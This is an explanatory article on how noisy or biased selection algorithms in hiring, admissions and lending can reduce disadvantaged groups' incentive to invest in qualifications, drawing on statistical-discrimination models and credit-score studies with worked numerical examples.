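# How Biased Selection Algorithms Discourage Investment by Disadvantaged Groups

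## How a selection algorithm can discourage investment

A selection algorithm is a rule, usually one that a computer has learned from past cases, for deciding which applicants get a job, a college place or a loan. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use such algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Much of the debate about their fairness concerns the decisions themselves, but economists and computer scientists have also studied how they affect what people do before applying. Study, training and test preparation take time and money, and economists call such effort investment. If an algorithm reduces the benefit of investment for the members of one group, they have reason to invest less, and later data on the group then seem to confirm the algorithm's judgments.

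### Once round the loop

An applicant to a selective college is deciding whether to pay for six months of courses before she applies. The college cannot directly see whether she has the skills its programme demands, so an algorithm decides whether to admit her based on her test score and letters of recommendation. The courses would give her the skills but would not guarantee a good score, and she might get in without them, so her decision depends on how much they would raise her chance of admission. Among earlier applicants from her group, the college admitted 50% of those with the skills and 30% of those without, which suggests that the courses would raise her chance by 20 percentage points. In another group, whose scores and letters reflect skill more accurately, the rates are 75% and 20%, so the same courses would raise an applicant's chance by 55 points. If the courses cost everyone the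 same and everyone values a place equally, it may make sense for an applicant from the other group to pay for them but not for her.

Suppose that many people in her group reason as she does, and the number with the skills falls from 40 to 20 in every 100 applicants. Out of each 100, the college used to admit 20 with the skills and 18 without. Under the same rule, it now admits 10 with the skills and 24 without. If the college counts a skilled student as a gain of 2 and an unskilled one as a loss of 1, its gain of 22 has become a loss of 4. The college therefore refits the algorithm to the new data, and the new version requires stronger scores and letters from applicants like her. Suppose it admits 25% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled, which gives the college a small gain of 2. Taking the courses now raises the chance of admission for the next applicant from her group by only 15 percentage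 points, so fewer people will take them.

The figures are invented, but Liu, Wilson and colleagues describe the same loop in general terms in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019). They assume that people judge what investment would bring them by how the algorithm has rewarded others in their group. They also suggest why two groups might start with different odds. For example, letter writers tend to describe equally competent men and women differently, and affluent students can afford extracurricular activities that others cannot. The algorithm then receives different information about equally able people, and it may identify the able members of one group less well.

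The loop can break because applicants may not know their odds of admission, or may study for unrelated reasons. If the college had been admitting nearly everyone, a stricter rule would instead give people a reason to study that they had lacked.

### The basic terms

In this research, an applicant is *qualified* if she has the skill or trait that the institution wants but cannot observe directly. The *measured attribute* is what the algorithm observes and scores, such as a test result. The table sorts 100 applicants from the first group, before anyone changed their behaviour, by whether they were qualified and what the algorithm decided.

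| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 20 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Unqualified | 18 (false positives) | 42 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The *qualification rate* is the share of the group that is qualified, here 40%. The *true positive rate* is the share of the qualified whom the algorithm accepts, 20 out of 40, or 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share of the unqualified whom it accepts, 18 out of 60, or 30%. These last two rates are the chances of acceptance that the applicant compared. The *return to investment* is the difference between them multiplied by the reward for being accepted. The *acceptance rate* is the share of the whole group that the algorithm accepts, 38%. *Retraining* means refitting the rule to data from people who have responded to the previous rule, as the college did.

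The acceptance rate is the easiest of these figures to obtain, but it is a poor measure of incentives. A college with a 100% acceptance rate would give nobody a reason to study. Acceptance rates are nevertheless the first test under US employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule", a hiring procedure invites scrutiny when one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to about 4.2 million applications that passed through pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score applicants on how they play a set of online games. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, which is well within the rule. But 10.62% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications.

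That is good evidence of unequal outcomes from a system in real use. It does not show whether preparation helped Black applicants less than others, because the study did not measure how well the game scores predict performance at work. Without knowing who was qualified, one cannot compute true or false positive rates.

### Prejudice, statistical discrimination and algorithmic bias

One reason a group may face a low return on investment is prejudice, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Cowgill and Tucker (2019) explain in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* that a prejudiced recruiter gets satisfaction from choosing a favourite type of worker and will accept poorer performance to get it.

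Statistical discrimination does not require prejudice. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as the use of observable characteristics, such as race or sex, as a proxy for unobservable characteristics that affect the outcome. An employer who discriminates only in this way cares only about productivity, and would ignore group membership if they could observe each person's productivity directly.

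Algorithmic bias here means a fault in an algorithm's data, labels or design. Cowgill and Tucker give examples of each. A firm knows how its employees performed but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so its training data are lopsided. A worker whose supervisor treats her unfairly may be recorded as a poor performer, and an algorithm will then associate people like her with poor performance. For design, they cite a commercial health algorithm that produced racial disparities because its makers set it to predict the cost of care, although the real concern was health. The choice of training examples also matters in hiring. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database, so the client's own choice of staff defined a good candidate.

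Repairing such faults does not remove statistical discrimination. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this point about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. A model trained on perfectly representative data can still disadvantage Black defendants, because their group has a higher average arrest rate and the model uses that average to score each of them.

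Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, since they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. By that standard, the college in the example did nothing wrong when it switched to the more profitable rule after its old one began to lose money, even though the group ended up worse off.

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, observe that work on algorithmic fairness usually takes people's traits as given and measures how evenly an algorithm's errors fall. In theories of statistical discrimination, those traits often depend on people's investments and change when the decision rule changes. A fairness audit that takes traits as given could examine the college in either year without detecting that the rule had helped to halve the number of qualified applicants.

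### Where the idea comes from

The theory was first applied to employers, decades before anyone used machine learning to hire. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, starts with a traveller in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel, believing that the hotel restaurant is probably worse and that finding out would be too much trouble. An employer who believes that one group is less qualified on average, and finds it costly to assess individuals, reasons the same way about applicants.

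In Phelps's model, this employer sees a test score that measures each applicant's promise with some error. The best prediction combines the applicant's score with the group's average, and gives the average more weight when the score is noisier. Two applicants from different groups can therefore have the same score but receive different predictions. If the employer thinks one group has a lower average, its members receive lower predictions at every score. If the employer thinks the test is less reliable for that group, a high score raises its members' predictions less, and a low score lowers them less.

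Unreliable scores matter most for investment, because people gain little from raising a score that carries little weight. Phelps did not pursue this. His model takes the differences between groups as given, and nobody in it decides how much to study. Lundberg and Startz added that decision in 1983 and found, as Fang and Moro report, that the group with the noisier scores invests less even if both groups start with the same ability. Phelps did not claim to know how much actual discrimination was statistical, but he warned that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

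Phelps acknowledged that Kenneth Arrow had independently developed a statistical theory of discrimination, and economists often cite the two theories together. Fang and Moro argue that the two explain different things. In Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 working paper published in 1973, the groups need not differ to begin with. Firms have skilled and unskilled jobs. They can observe a worker's race for free but must spend money to find out whether the worker is skilled. Workers acquire skill if the extra wage is worth more to them than the cost of acquiring it.

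A hypothetical example shows how a firm's belief about a group can become self-fulfilling. Suppose a skilled worker produces $50,000 a year and the check costs $5,000 per person. If the firm believes half of a group is skilled, it expects to pay for two checks to find one skilled worker, which leaves $40,000 for the wage. If it believes only one in five is skilled, it expects to pay for five checks and can offer just $25,000. Fewer members of the group will acquire the skill at the lower wage, so the firm's low opinion of the group proves correct. If the firm had started with a high opinion of the same people, that could have proved correct too.

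Fang and Moro point out a problem in Arrow's model. An unskilled worker who takes a skilled job ends up with nothing, while the unskilled job would have paid a wage, so no unskilled worker should accept a skilled job. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, gave the argument its standard form, in which employers see only a noisy signal of who has invested.

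### Why accurate predictions can keep the loop going

Cowgill and Tucker applied this reasoning to algorithms. They note that many algorithmic predictions help cause the outcomes they predict, and that developers then treat those outcomes as the truth when they build the next version. In their example, employers check applicants' credit scores. People with low scores don't get work, lose income and fall behind on their bills, and their scores drop further.

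Cowgill studied bail hearings in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw COMPAS scores only as low, medium or high. Defendants whose underlying score fell just above a cut-off had almost the same predicted risk as those just below it, but they spent one to four weeks longer in jail before trial, on average. The longer detention was associated with a small rise in reoffending over the next two years. In 2019 Cowgill and Tucker knew of no other well-identified causal evidence of an algorithmic feedback loop. Cowgill's study shows that a prediction can change the outcome it was meant to forecast. It is weaker evidence about investment, because the defendants' outcomes changed through detention rather than through a decision to prepare less. The credit-score example has the same limitation, since a worker can fall into that trap without deciding to invest less.

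Their main point about investment is that Arrow's self-fulfilling loop does not depend on a mistaken prediction, so better statistics may not correct it. In the college example, a model that predicted 20 qualified applicants per 100 in the second intake would be exactly right. An auditor who compared its predictions with the results would find no error, and more data of the same kind would only confirm the predictions. Those data would not show how many people would have qualified under a rule that rewarded them better.

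Here, an accurate algorithm is one that is correct on average given what it can observe, though it can still be wrong about individuals. Liu and colleagues prove that if a rule could identify qualified people in every group without error, there would be only one lasting outcome in which anyone qualifies, and in it every group would invest as much as the reward can justify. Better measurement can therefore help, and Cowgill and Tucker expect richer data on individuals to make crude group proxies less useful. But real test scores and CVs are far from perfect measures, so an algorithm can be right about a group on average and still give its members too little reason to invest.

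To judge whether a particular algorithm discourages investment, one needs to know each group's true and false positive rates, the value of being accepted and the cost of preparing, not just the algorithm's accuracy or acceptance rates. From these one can calculate how much each group gains by investing and work out where repeated retraining is likely to lead. This is still only a prediction about behavior, so experiments and field data are needed to show whether people do invest less. The answer affects whether it makes more sense to change the rule, improve the measurement or lower the cost of preparing.

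## Calculating what investment pays in each group

In the college example, the courses would raise the first applicant's chance of admission by 20 percentage points and the second applicant's by 55. Each applicant's decision to take them also depends on what a place is worth to her and what the courses cost. If a place is worth $20,000 to each, the courses are worth $4,000 to the first applicant and $11,000 to the second. If they cost $6,000, only the second applicant would take them.

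Liu and colleagues state the condition in general form. Let *w* be the reward for acceptance, *C* the person's cost of investing, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates in that person's group. Someone who invests can expect *w* × TPR − *C*. Someone who does not invest can still expect *w* × FPR, because the algorithm accepts some unqualified people. Investing pays if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

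*w* × (TPR − FPR) > *C*

The left-hand side is the return to investment. Costs vary from person to person, since one applicant may know half the material already while another would have to give up a job to study. Let *G*(*x*) be the share of the group whose cost is below *x*. Everyone whose cost is below the return invests, so the group's qualification rate is:

*G*(*w* × (TPR − FPR))

A group can therefore have a low qualification rate either because the algorithm gives its members little return on investing or because investing requires a lot from them, which the algorithm does not cause.

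Liu and colleagues mostly assume that costs have the same distribution in every group. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let costs, rewards and the quality of the scores all differ by group. They also allow negative costs, for people who would study anyway because they like it. When the return is zero, the qualification rate falls only to the share of such people. They define the reward as the value of acceptance minus the value of rejection, so an applicant with a good second choice has less to gain from a place.

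The formula makes two assumptions that need checking in any real case. The first is that investing is certain to make a person qualified. If the courses raise the chance of having the skills from 10% to 70%, the return is only 60% of what the formula gives. The second is that a newly qualified person has the same chance of being selected as members of the group who were already qualified. Those members may have other advantages that the algorithm rewards, such as a parent who can edit an application. If so, TPR − FPR overstates how much the courses alone would raise a person's chance of selection.

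### Strict rules, lenient rules and acceptance rates

A worked example shows how the return depends on the rule. The reward is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the qualification rate equals the return. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people. The algorithm accepts everyone who scores above a threshold. In the last row of the table, the standard deviation is 2, which makes the score a noisier measure of who is qualified.

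| Threshold | Standard deviation | TPR | FPR | Return | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 93% | 69% | 0.24 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 31% | 7% | 0.24 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 44% |

Investing adds one point to a person's expected score. The extra point changes the decision only for people who would otherwise have fallen less than one point short. With the threshold at 0.5, this group is 38% of people. It falls to 24% with the threshold at 1.5, because most people would fail even with the extra point, and also to 24% with the threshold at −0.5, because most would pass without it. A threshold that is one point too low therefore discourages investment as much as one that is one point too high. The return is highest when the threshold is set at the score that qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to get, which in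 this example is midway between the two means.

The strict rule accepts 13% of the group and the lenient one accepts 75%, yet both give people the same incentive to invest, so the acceptance rate alone does not show how much investment pays. A firm can also treat groups unequally while giving them equal returns. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) includes a fairness criterion that requires TPR − FPR to be the same in every group. A firm could meet it by setting the threshold at 1.5 for one group and −0.5 for another.

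A group's average wage can be similarly misleading about its return to skill. In *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) describe an economy in which skilled workers produce 1, unskilled workers produce 0, and competing firms pay each worker their expected output. If firms can observe nothing about individuals, they pay everyone in a group the same wage, equal to the share of the group they believe to be skilled. The group may be well paid on average, but acquiring skill earns its members nothing extra. If firms could observe skill perfectly, skilled workers would earn 1 and unskilled workers 0. If firms had previously overrated the group, its average pay would fall, while its return to skill would rise from 0 to its maximum of 1.

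The return can even be negative, if the algorithm accepts unqualified people more often than qualified ones. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, prove that such a rule can be the most accurate one available. If hardly anyone in a group qualifies, a designer can be right about nearly everybody by assuming that nobody does. A designer who cares only about accuracy, and who foresees how people will respond, may increase accuracy by discouraging them from becoming qualified. The result requires the designer to commit to a rule in advance with this response in mind, which a firm that simply refits its model to last year's data does not do. Penn and Patty also show that certain other objectives, such as a minimum share of qualified people among those accepted, rule out this perverse result.

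### Which kinds of bias lower the return

If an algorithm deducts points from every member of a group, perhaps because it marks down the schools they attended, the effect is the same as raising the group's threshold by that number of points. In the worked example, a one-point penalty cuts the return from 0.38 to 0.24 when the threshold is 0.5. When the threshold is −0.5, the same penalty raises the return from 0.24 to 0.38, because acceptance is no longer close to automatic. A penalty therefore lowers the return only if the threshold is already near or above the level at which the return peaks. Whether it raises or lowers the return, the penalty is unfair to the people who lose places because of it.

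Near the peak, a small penalty hardly changes the return. Deducting 0.3 points at a threshold of 0.5 lowers the return from 0.38 to 0.37, while the group's acceptance rate falls from 46% to 35%. That is 76% of the rate for a group without the penalty, so the rule would fail the four-fifths test. Doubling the noise instead cuts the return by almost half, to 0.20, but the acceptance rate is 44%, which passes the test easily. An auditor who looked only at acceptance rates would therefore flag the penalty but not the noise, even though the noise reduces the incentive to invest much more.

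Unless the threshold is extreme, noise lowers the return because it makes a qualified person more likely to fail and an unqualified one more likely to pass. At a threshold of 2.5, qualified people with the less noisy score pass only 7% of the time and the return is 0.06. Doubling the noise raises the return to 0.12, because investing now gives people a realistic chance of passing. In this example, extra noise raises the return when the threshold is above about 1.9 or below about −0.9, and lowers it in between. These figures assume a fixed threshold, but an institution that knew a group's scores were noisier would probably change the threshold too.

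A different problem arises if the algorithm scores features that fit another group better. A firm might train its model mostly on graduates who showed their skill through internships, while people in a second group usually acquire the same skill in paid work that the model ignores. Investment then raises the second group's scores by less. If it adds half a point rather than one, the true positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 69% to 50%, the false positive rate stays at 31%, and the return falls to 0.19. Unlike a points penalty, this reduces the return at every threshold, because a smaller gain lifts fewer people over it.

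Finally, the reward for being accepted may be smaller for one group. An employer may hire two equally skilled people and promote only one of them, or a lender may approve two borrowers and charge one a higher rate. If acceptance is worth 0.6 to one group and 1 to the other, a rule with a threshold of 0.5 gives the first group a return of 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the second. An audit of the algorithm's decisions would not detect this difference, because the error rates are identical. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, show that equal error rates make a person's incentives independent of their group, provided that people's preferences don't depend on their group either. That condition fails when one group gets less out of acceptance.

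Equal returns are not always the best target. In a model of crime, *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) compares policies that equalise the groups' incentives to obey the law with policies that equalise their false positive or false negative rates. For some patterns of scores, equalising incentives leads to more crime, because it weakens at least one group's incentive and strengthens none.

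### Estimating the return when outcomes are missing

To estimate the return, an auditor first has to choose an outcome that indicates who was qualified, such as repaying a loan or completing a degree. For each group, the auditor then calculates the rates at which the algorithm accepted qualified and unqualified people at the threshold in use. The auditor multiplies the difference between the two rates by the value of acceptance to that group. Liu and colleagues assume that the institution knows both rates exactly. Real institutions usually don't, because they see outcomes only for the people they accept. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and lenders call it reject inference.

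In the college example, the college admitted 38 of every 100 applicants from the first group and later learned that 20 of those 38 had the skills. It never learned how many of the 62 rejected applicants had them, and the gap between the true and false positive rates depends on that number. The true number was 20, which gave a gap of 20 points, but the college's records would have been the same if it had been 6 or 30. With 6, the true positive rate would have been 77%, the false positive rate 24% and the gap 53 points. With 30, the gap would have been 4 points.

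Dropping the rejected applicants from the analysis does not solve the problem, because the algorithm did not reject them at random. The cleanest solution would be to accept a small random sample of the people the institution would normally reject and see how they do, but few institutions are willing to take the losses.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found two substitutes in the US mortgage market. They linked credit records for 50 million people to data on their homes, incomes and lenders. The first substitute is how applicants repaid their other debts. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card, so the researchers could check whether a rejected applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the following two years. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.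 It is still a proxy, because someone may miss card payments but keep paying the mortgage.

The second method uses changes in lenders' leniency. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks meet the credit needs of all parts of their communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. Some of the extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have rejected. If the bank's screening were useless, these marginal borrowers would default no more often than its average borrower. The better the screening, the larger the difference in default rates. The method gives direct evidence only about people close to the cut-off. For applicants far below it, Blattner and Nelson have to assume that default risk and noise follow normal distributions.

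Faulty records of the outcome are a separate source of error in the measured gap. Suppose the college's records wrongly list half of the first group's qualified applicants as unqualified, whether or not it admitted them. The measured true positive rate remains 50%, but the measured false positive rate rises from 30% to 35%, so the gap appears to be 15 points rather than 20. Errors can also make the gap look too large. If 10 of the 18 unqualified applicants whom the college admitted learned the skills there, an auditor who tested everyone afterwards would find a gap of 44 points, because the college would get credit for spotting skills that it had taught. In lending, Blattner and Nelson note that some lenders do not report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. If one group uses those lenders more, its members' records will show fewer missed payments than they should.

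### Evidence from credit scores

Blattner and Nelson used their data to test whether a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, separates good risks from bad ones equally well in different groups. For each group, they plotted the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold, counting people as qualified if they did not default. The height of this curve above the diagonal at any threshold is TPR − FPR, the part of the return that depends on the algorithm. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the score's accuracy across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

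The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Even a small percentage drop in AUC can be a large loss, because a worthless score already has an AUC of 0.5. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.76, and reducing it by 7% would lower the best return that any threshold could offer from 0.38 to 0.30, a loss of more than a fifth. The real loss at the thresholds mortgage lenders use could be larger or smaller, because the AUC is an average that includes thresholds no lender would choose.

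The second method gave similar results. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In their model, this larger noise cuts the AUC by only 5%, because applicants also differ widely in their true risk of default. The 2.2 figure therefore should not be used directly in the worked example, where doubling the noise cut the AUC by 16%.

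Blattner and Nelson then looked for the source of the noise. They trained several kinds of model on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 items from their credit reports. If the gap in accuracy arose because a single model fitted the majority better, separate models for each group should have narrowed it. Neither separate models nor giving the smaller groups more weight in training narrowed it much. Differences in credit records explained about half of the gap. Disadvantaged applicants more often had few loans, short histories, past defaults or only one type of credit. This evidence suggests that the trouble in mortgage lending is mostly noise rather than features that fit another group better, and that a more sophisticated algorithm would not remove it.

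Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better algorithms. They compared a standard credit score with their own machine-learning model and found that the standard score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. The two results are partly compatible, since a better model can make predictions more accurate for a disadvantaged group but still less accurate than for groups whose records contain more information. The results differ on how much lenders could gain without collecting new data.

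Blattner and Nelson calculated that making the scores equally precise would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Their calculation keeps each group's risk of default fixed, so it leaves out the effect at issue here, that borrowers might put more effort into managing their finances if lenders were better able to recognise that effort.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), the most comprehensive later study, linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. In the general population, Black Americans' lower scores mostly reflected late payments early in adulthood, often on phone and utility bills, rather than thin files. By age 30, Black Americans had about as many accounts on file as White Americans, an average of 10 compared with 11. By one measure, the score also understated Black borrowers' risk relative to White borrowers'.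 Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White individuals fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years.

This does not mean that the return to good financial habits was higher for them. Bakker and colleagues also found that among people with the same later repayment record, some groups had started with lower scores than others. If lenders use one cut-off for everyone, a group whose reliable and unreliable borrowers both have lower scores will have lower true and false positive rates. Whether its return is higher or lower than other groups' depends on which rate is further below theirs, and the share of people who default at a given score does not show which. The gap at a score of 650 may not even reflect bias in the usual sense, because Blattner and Nelson show by simulation that noise alone can produce such a pattern when groups differ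 in their underlying default rates.

A higher rate of late payment also doesn't prove that a group had less reason to pay on time. Bakker and colleagues studied families who moved and concluded that childhood exposure to a place accounts for more than half of the differences in late payment between home towns. People who grew up in different places may differ in their habits, knowledge or access to help. These differences would mostly affect the cost of investing in the formula, and they could persist under an algorithm that treated everyone alike.

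There is less evidence of this kind outside credit. Escudé and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Rothstein, which found that SAT scores, used in US college admissions, predict academic ability less well for poorer students than for richer ones. The scores are therefore noisier for poorer students in the sense used here, but the return on investment also depends on where colleges set their thresholds and what else they consider.

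### What people believe investment will bring

Even a perfect estimate of the return might not predict how people behave, because they act on the return they expect. Liu and colleagues assume that people judge the return by how others in their group have fared, which is hard to do. A teenager may know which of her older neighbours got into college, but she is unlikely to know how many equally capable neighbours the college turned down, so she has a selective labels problem of her own.

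Suppose the applicant in the college example thinks her chance of admission is 45% with the courses and 40% without. She expects the courses to raise her chance by 5 percentage points, when they would actually raise it by 20. If a place is worth $20,000 to her, she will pay no more than $1,000 for the courses, although they are worth $4,000. Improving the algorithm would not change her decision unless she heard about the improvement and believed it. People can also overestimate the return, and they may then keep investing under a rule that rewards it little.

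Surveys seldom measure the return people expect from investment. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 61% of US adults were very confident that they would be approved for a credit card if they applied, down from 65% in 2021. This figure measures expected acceptance and, like the acceptance rate itself, doesn't show how much investment improves a person's chances. Someone may be confident because lenders approve almost anybody, or because they have repaid their debts carefully for years. To measure the expected return, researchers would have to ask people how likely approval would be after two years of paying every bill on time, how likely it would be after two years of missing some, and what approval is worth to them. An auditor could then compare each group's expected return with the actual one to see whether people are responding to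 the algorithm or to a mistaken idea of it.

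## Finding self-confirming outcomes when groups start out alike

An applicant's return to investment depends on the institution's selection rule. The institution chooses that rule based on how many applicants it thinks are qualified, and the number who are qualified depends on how well the rule rewards investment. In equilibrium, the rule is the best one for the institution given how many people invest, and the people who invest are exactly those for whom the rule makes it worthwhile. Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes* shows that the same group can have several equilibria. Two groups with the same ability and investment costs, and an equally accurate test, can therefore end up with very different qualification rates, and the institution will be correct in believing that members of one group are less likely to be qualified.

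### The employer's threshold and the workers' response

In Coate and Loury's model, many identical employers draw workers at random from a population made up of two groups, which employers can tell apart. Every worker can do an ordinary job, but only qualified workers can do a more demanding one, which all workers prefer. Each job pays both groups the same, so an employer decides only who gets the demanding job. This could mean hiring someone or promoting them from an entry-level post. Investment could mean working hard at school or learning good work habits.

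Workers know their own costs of investing and decide whether to invest before they meet an employer and take a test. The employer sees each worker's score and group, but not whether the worker is qualified. Qualified workers tend to score higher, to the same extent in both groups. The distribution of costs is also the same in both groups.

Suppose an employer believes that a share π of a group is qualified. It gains *g* from accepting a qualified worker and loses *l* from accepting an unqualified one. Let *L*(*s*) be the likelihood of score *s* among unqualified workers divided by its likelihood among qualified ones, so that *L* is low for high scores. The employer does best to accept a worker with score *s* if:

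*g*/*l* ≥ *L*(*s*) × (1 − π)/π

The right-hand side is the odds that this worker is unqualified. The employer's threshold is the lowest score that satisfies the condition. A lower π raises these odds at every score, so an employer who believes fewer members of a group are qualified demands a higher score from them. As before, workers invest if their cost is below *w* × (TPR − FPR), which is small when the threshold is very low or very high.

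Coate and Loury draw both relationships on one graph, with the threshold along the bottom and the qualification rate up the side. The employer's curve slopes downward, because a better opinion of the group goes with a lower threshold. The workers' curve rises and then falls. Each crossing of the two curves is an equilibrium, since the employer's belief there produces a threshold at which that share of workers invests. If no one would invest for its own sake, one crossing is at a rate of zero, because an employer who believes that nobody is qualified accepts nobody, which leaves workers no reason to invest. If the workers' curve rises above the employer's at any point, there are at least two more crossings. That always happens if the reward for acceptance is large enough, or if the gain from a good hire is large enough compared with the loss from a bad one.

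We can find the crossings without a graph, using the earlier bell-curve example with the less noisy score. Suppose the employer gains 2 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one. For each belief, the table gives the threshold the employer would choose and the share of the group who would then invest.

| Employer's belief | Best threshold | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75 | 4% |
| 10% | 2.00 | 14% |
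| 20% | 1.19 | 31% |
| 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 60% | −0.60 | 22% |

If the employer believes that 38% of a group is qualified, 38% will be. If it starts with a belief of 20%, it finds that 31% are qualified, lowers its threshold, and soon arrives at 38%. If it starts at 60%, it is so lenient that only 22% invest, but from there its belief also climbs to 38%. If it starts at 5%, it finds that only 4% are qualified, raises its threshold further, and ends at zero. The dividing line is a belief of about 7%, which is also self-confirming, but the slightest error would send it up to 38% or down to zero. The equilibrium at 7% is therefore unstable, while those at zero and 38% are stable. Coate and Loury argue that an unstable equilibrium is unlikely to sustain discrimination for long, because employers make small errors all the time.

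Several stable equilibria are possible but not inevitable. If the employer in this example lost as much from a bad hire as it gained from a good one, the only self-confirming belief would be zero, and every group would end up at zero whatever the employer first believed about it.

### How Arrow's model and Lundberg and Startz's model differ

In Arrow's model, a low opinion of a group leads to lower wages for the same work. Coate and Loury hold wages equal and let employers discriminate in assigning jobs, reasoning that unequal pay for the same work is flagrantly illegal and easy to detect. Their model fits selection algorithms better, because these accept or reject people but usually don't set pay. The two models agree on the main point, that the groups are identical until people form different beliefs about them.

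Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, assume a real difference between the groups, which is that the test is noisier for one of them. Firms compete for workers and pay each one the output they expect given that worker's score and group. Workers choose how much to invest, rather than whether to invest. As in Phelps's model, firms give a noisier score less weight. The weight is *V*/(*V* + *N*), where *V* is the variance of workers' productivity within the group and *N* is the variance of the test's error. If both are 1, the weight is a half, and a worker who becomes $1,000 more productive can expect $500 more in pay. If *N* is 3 and *V* is still 1, the weight is a quarter, and the same improvement brings $250. The group with the noisier scores invests less because it gets a smaller reward for investing.

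Each group in this model has only one equilibrium. If firms raised their estimate of a group's average, they would pay all its members more, including those who had not invested, so nobody's incentive to invest would change. Only a better test would strengthen that incentive. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the test works equally well for both groups, and a change in the employer's belief alone can change the outcome.

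Patty and Penn call a model "Phelpsian" if it begins with a difference between groups, and "Arrovian" if the groups differ only in what people believe about each other. An auditor who finds that a score is less accurate for one group has reason to suspect the first kind of problem. If the score is equally accurate across groups but the thresholds differ, the second kind is more likely, although higher costs in one group could produce the same pattern.

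### A worked example with three test results

Coate and Loury also give a simpler version of their model, in which the test has only three results. Suppose a qualified person has a 40% chance of "pass" and a 60% chance of "unclear", while an unqualified person has a 20% chance of "unclear" and an 80% chance of "fail". The reward for being hired is again 1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 3 from a bad one.

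Only qualified people pass and only unqualified people fail, so the employer hires everyone who passes, rejects everyone who fails, and has to decide only what to do about unclear results. Because hiring an unqualified person loses three times as much as hiring a qualified person gains, hiring someone is worthwhile only if they are at least 75% likely to be qualified. In a group where half the members are qualified, 100 applicants produce 40 unclear results, 30 from qualified people and 10 from unqualified people, so exactly 75% of the people with unclear results are qualified. The employer should therefore hire people with unclear results if it believes that at least half the group is qualified, and reject them otherwise.

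If the employer accepts unclear results, a qualified person is certain to be hired and an unqualified person has a 20% chance, so the return to investment is 0.8 and 80% of the group invest. If the employer rejects unclear results, a qualified person has a 40% chance and an unqualified person has none, so the return is 0.4 and 40% invest. Both outcomes are self-confirming because 80% is above the employer's 50% cut-off for accepting unclear results and 40% is below it.

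Suppose there are two groups of equal size, the Greens and the Blues, and the employer initially believes that 45% of Greens and 55% of Blues are qualified. Both beliefs could be guesses. After each cohort, the employer replaces its belief about each group with the share of that group who turned out to be qualified.

| Cohort | Group | Employer's belief | Decision on unclear results | Share who invest | Hired per 100 |
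|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greens | 45% | Reject | 40% | 16 |
| 1 | Blues | 55% | Accept | 80% | 84 |
| 2 | Greens | 40% | Reject | 40% | 16 |
| 2 | Blues | 80% | Accept | 80% | 84 |

Every later cohort repeats the second. The Greens' share of all hires stays at 16% and the Blues' at 84%, although the groups differed only by 10 points in the employer's initial beliefs. A gap of two points, between 49% and 51%, would have had the same effect. Even if the employer learned more slowly, moving only halfway towards the new figure each time, its beliefs would still diverge, from 45% to 42.5% and then 41.25% for the Greens, and from 55% to 67.5% and then 73.75% for the Blues.

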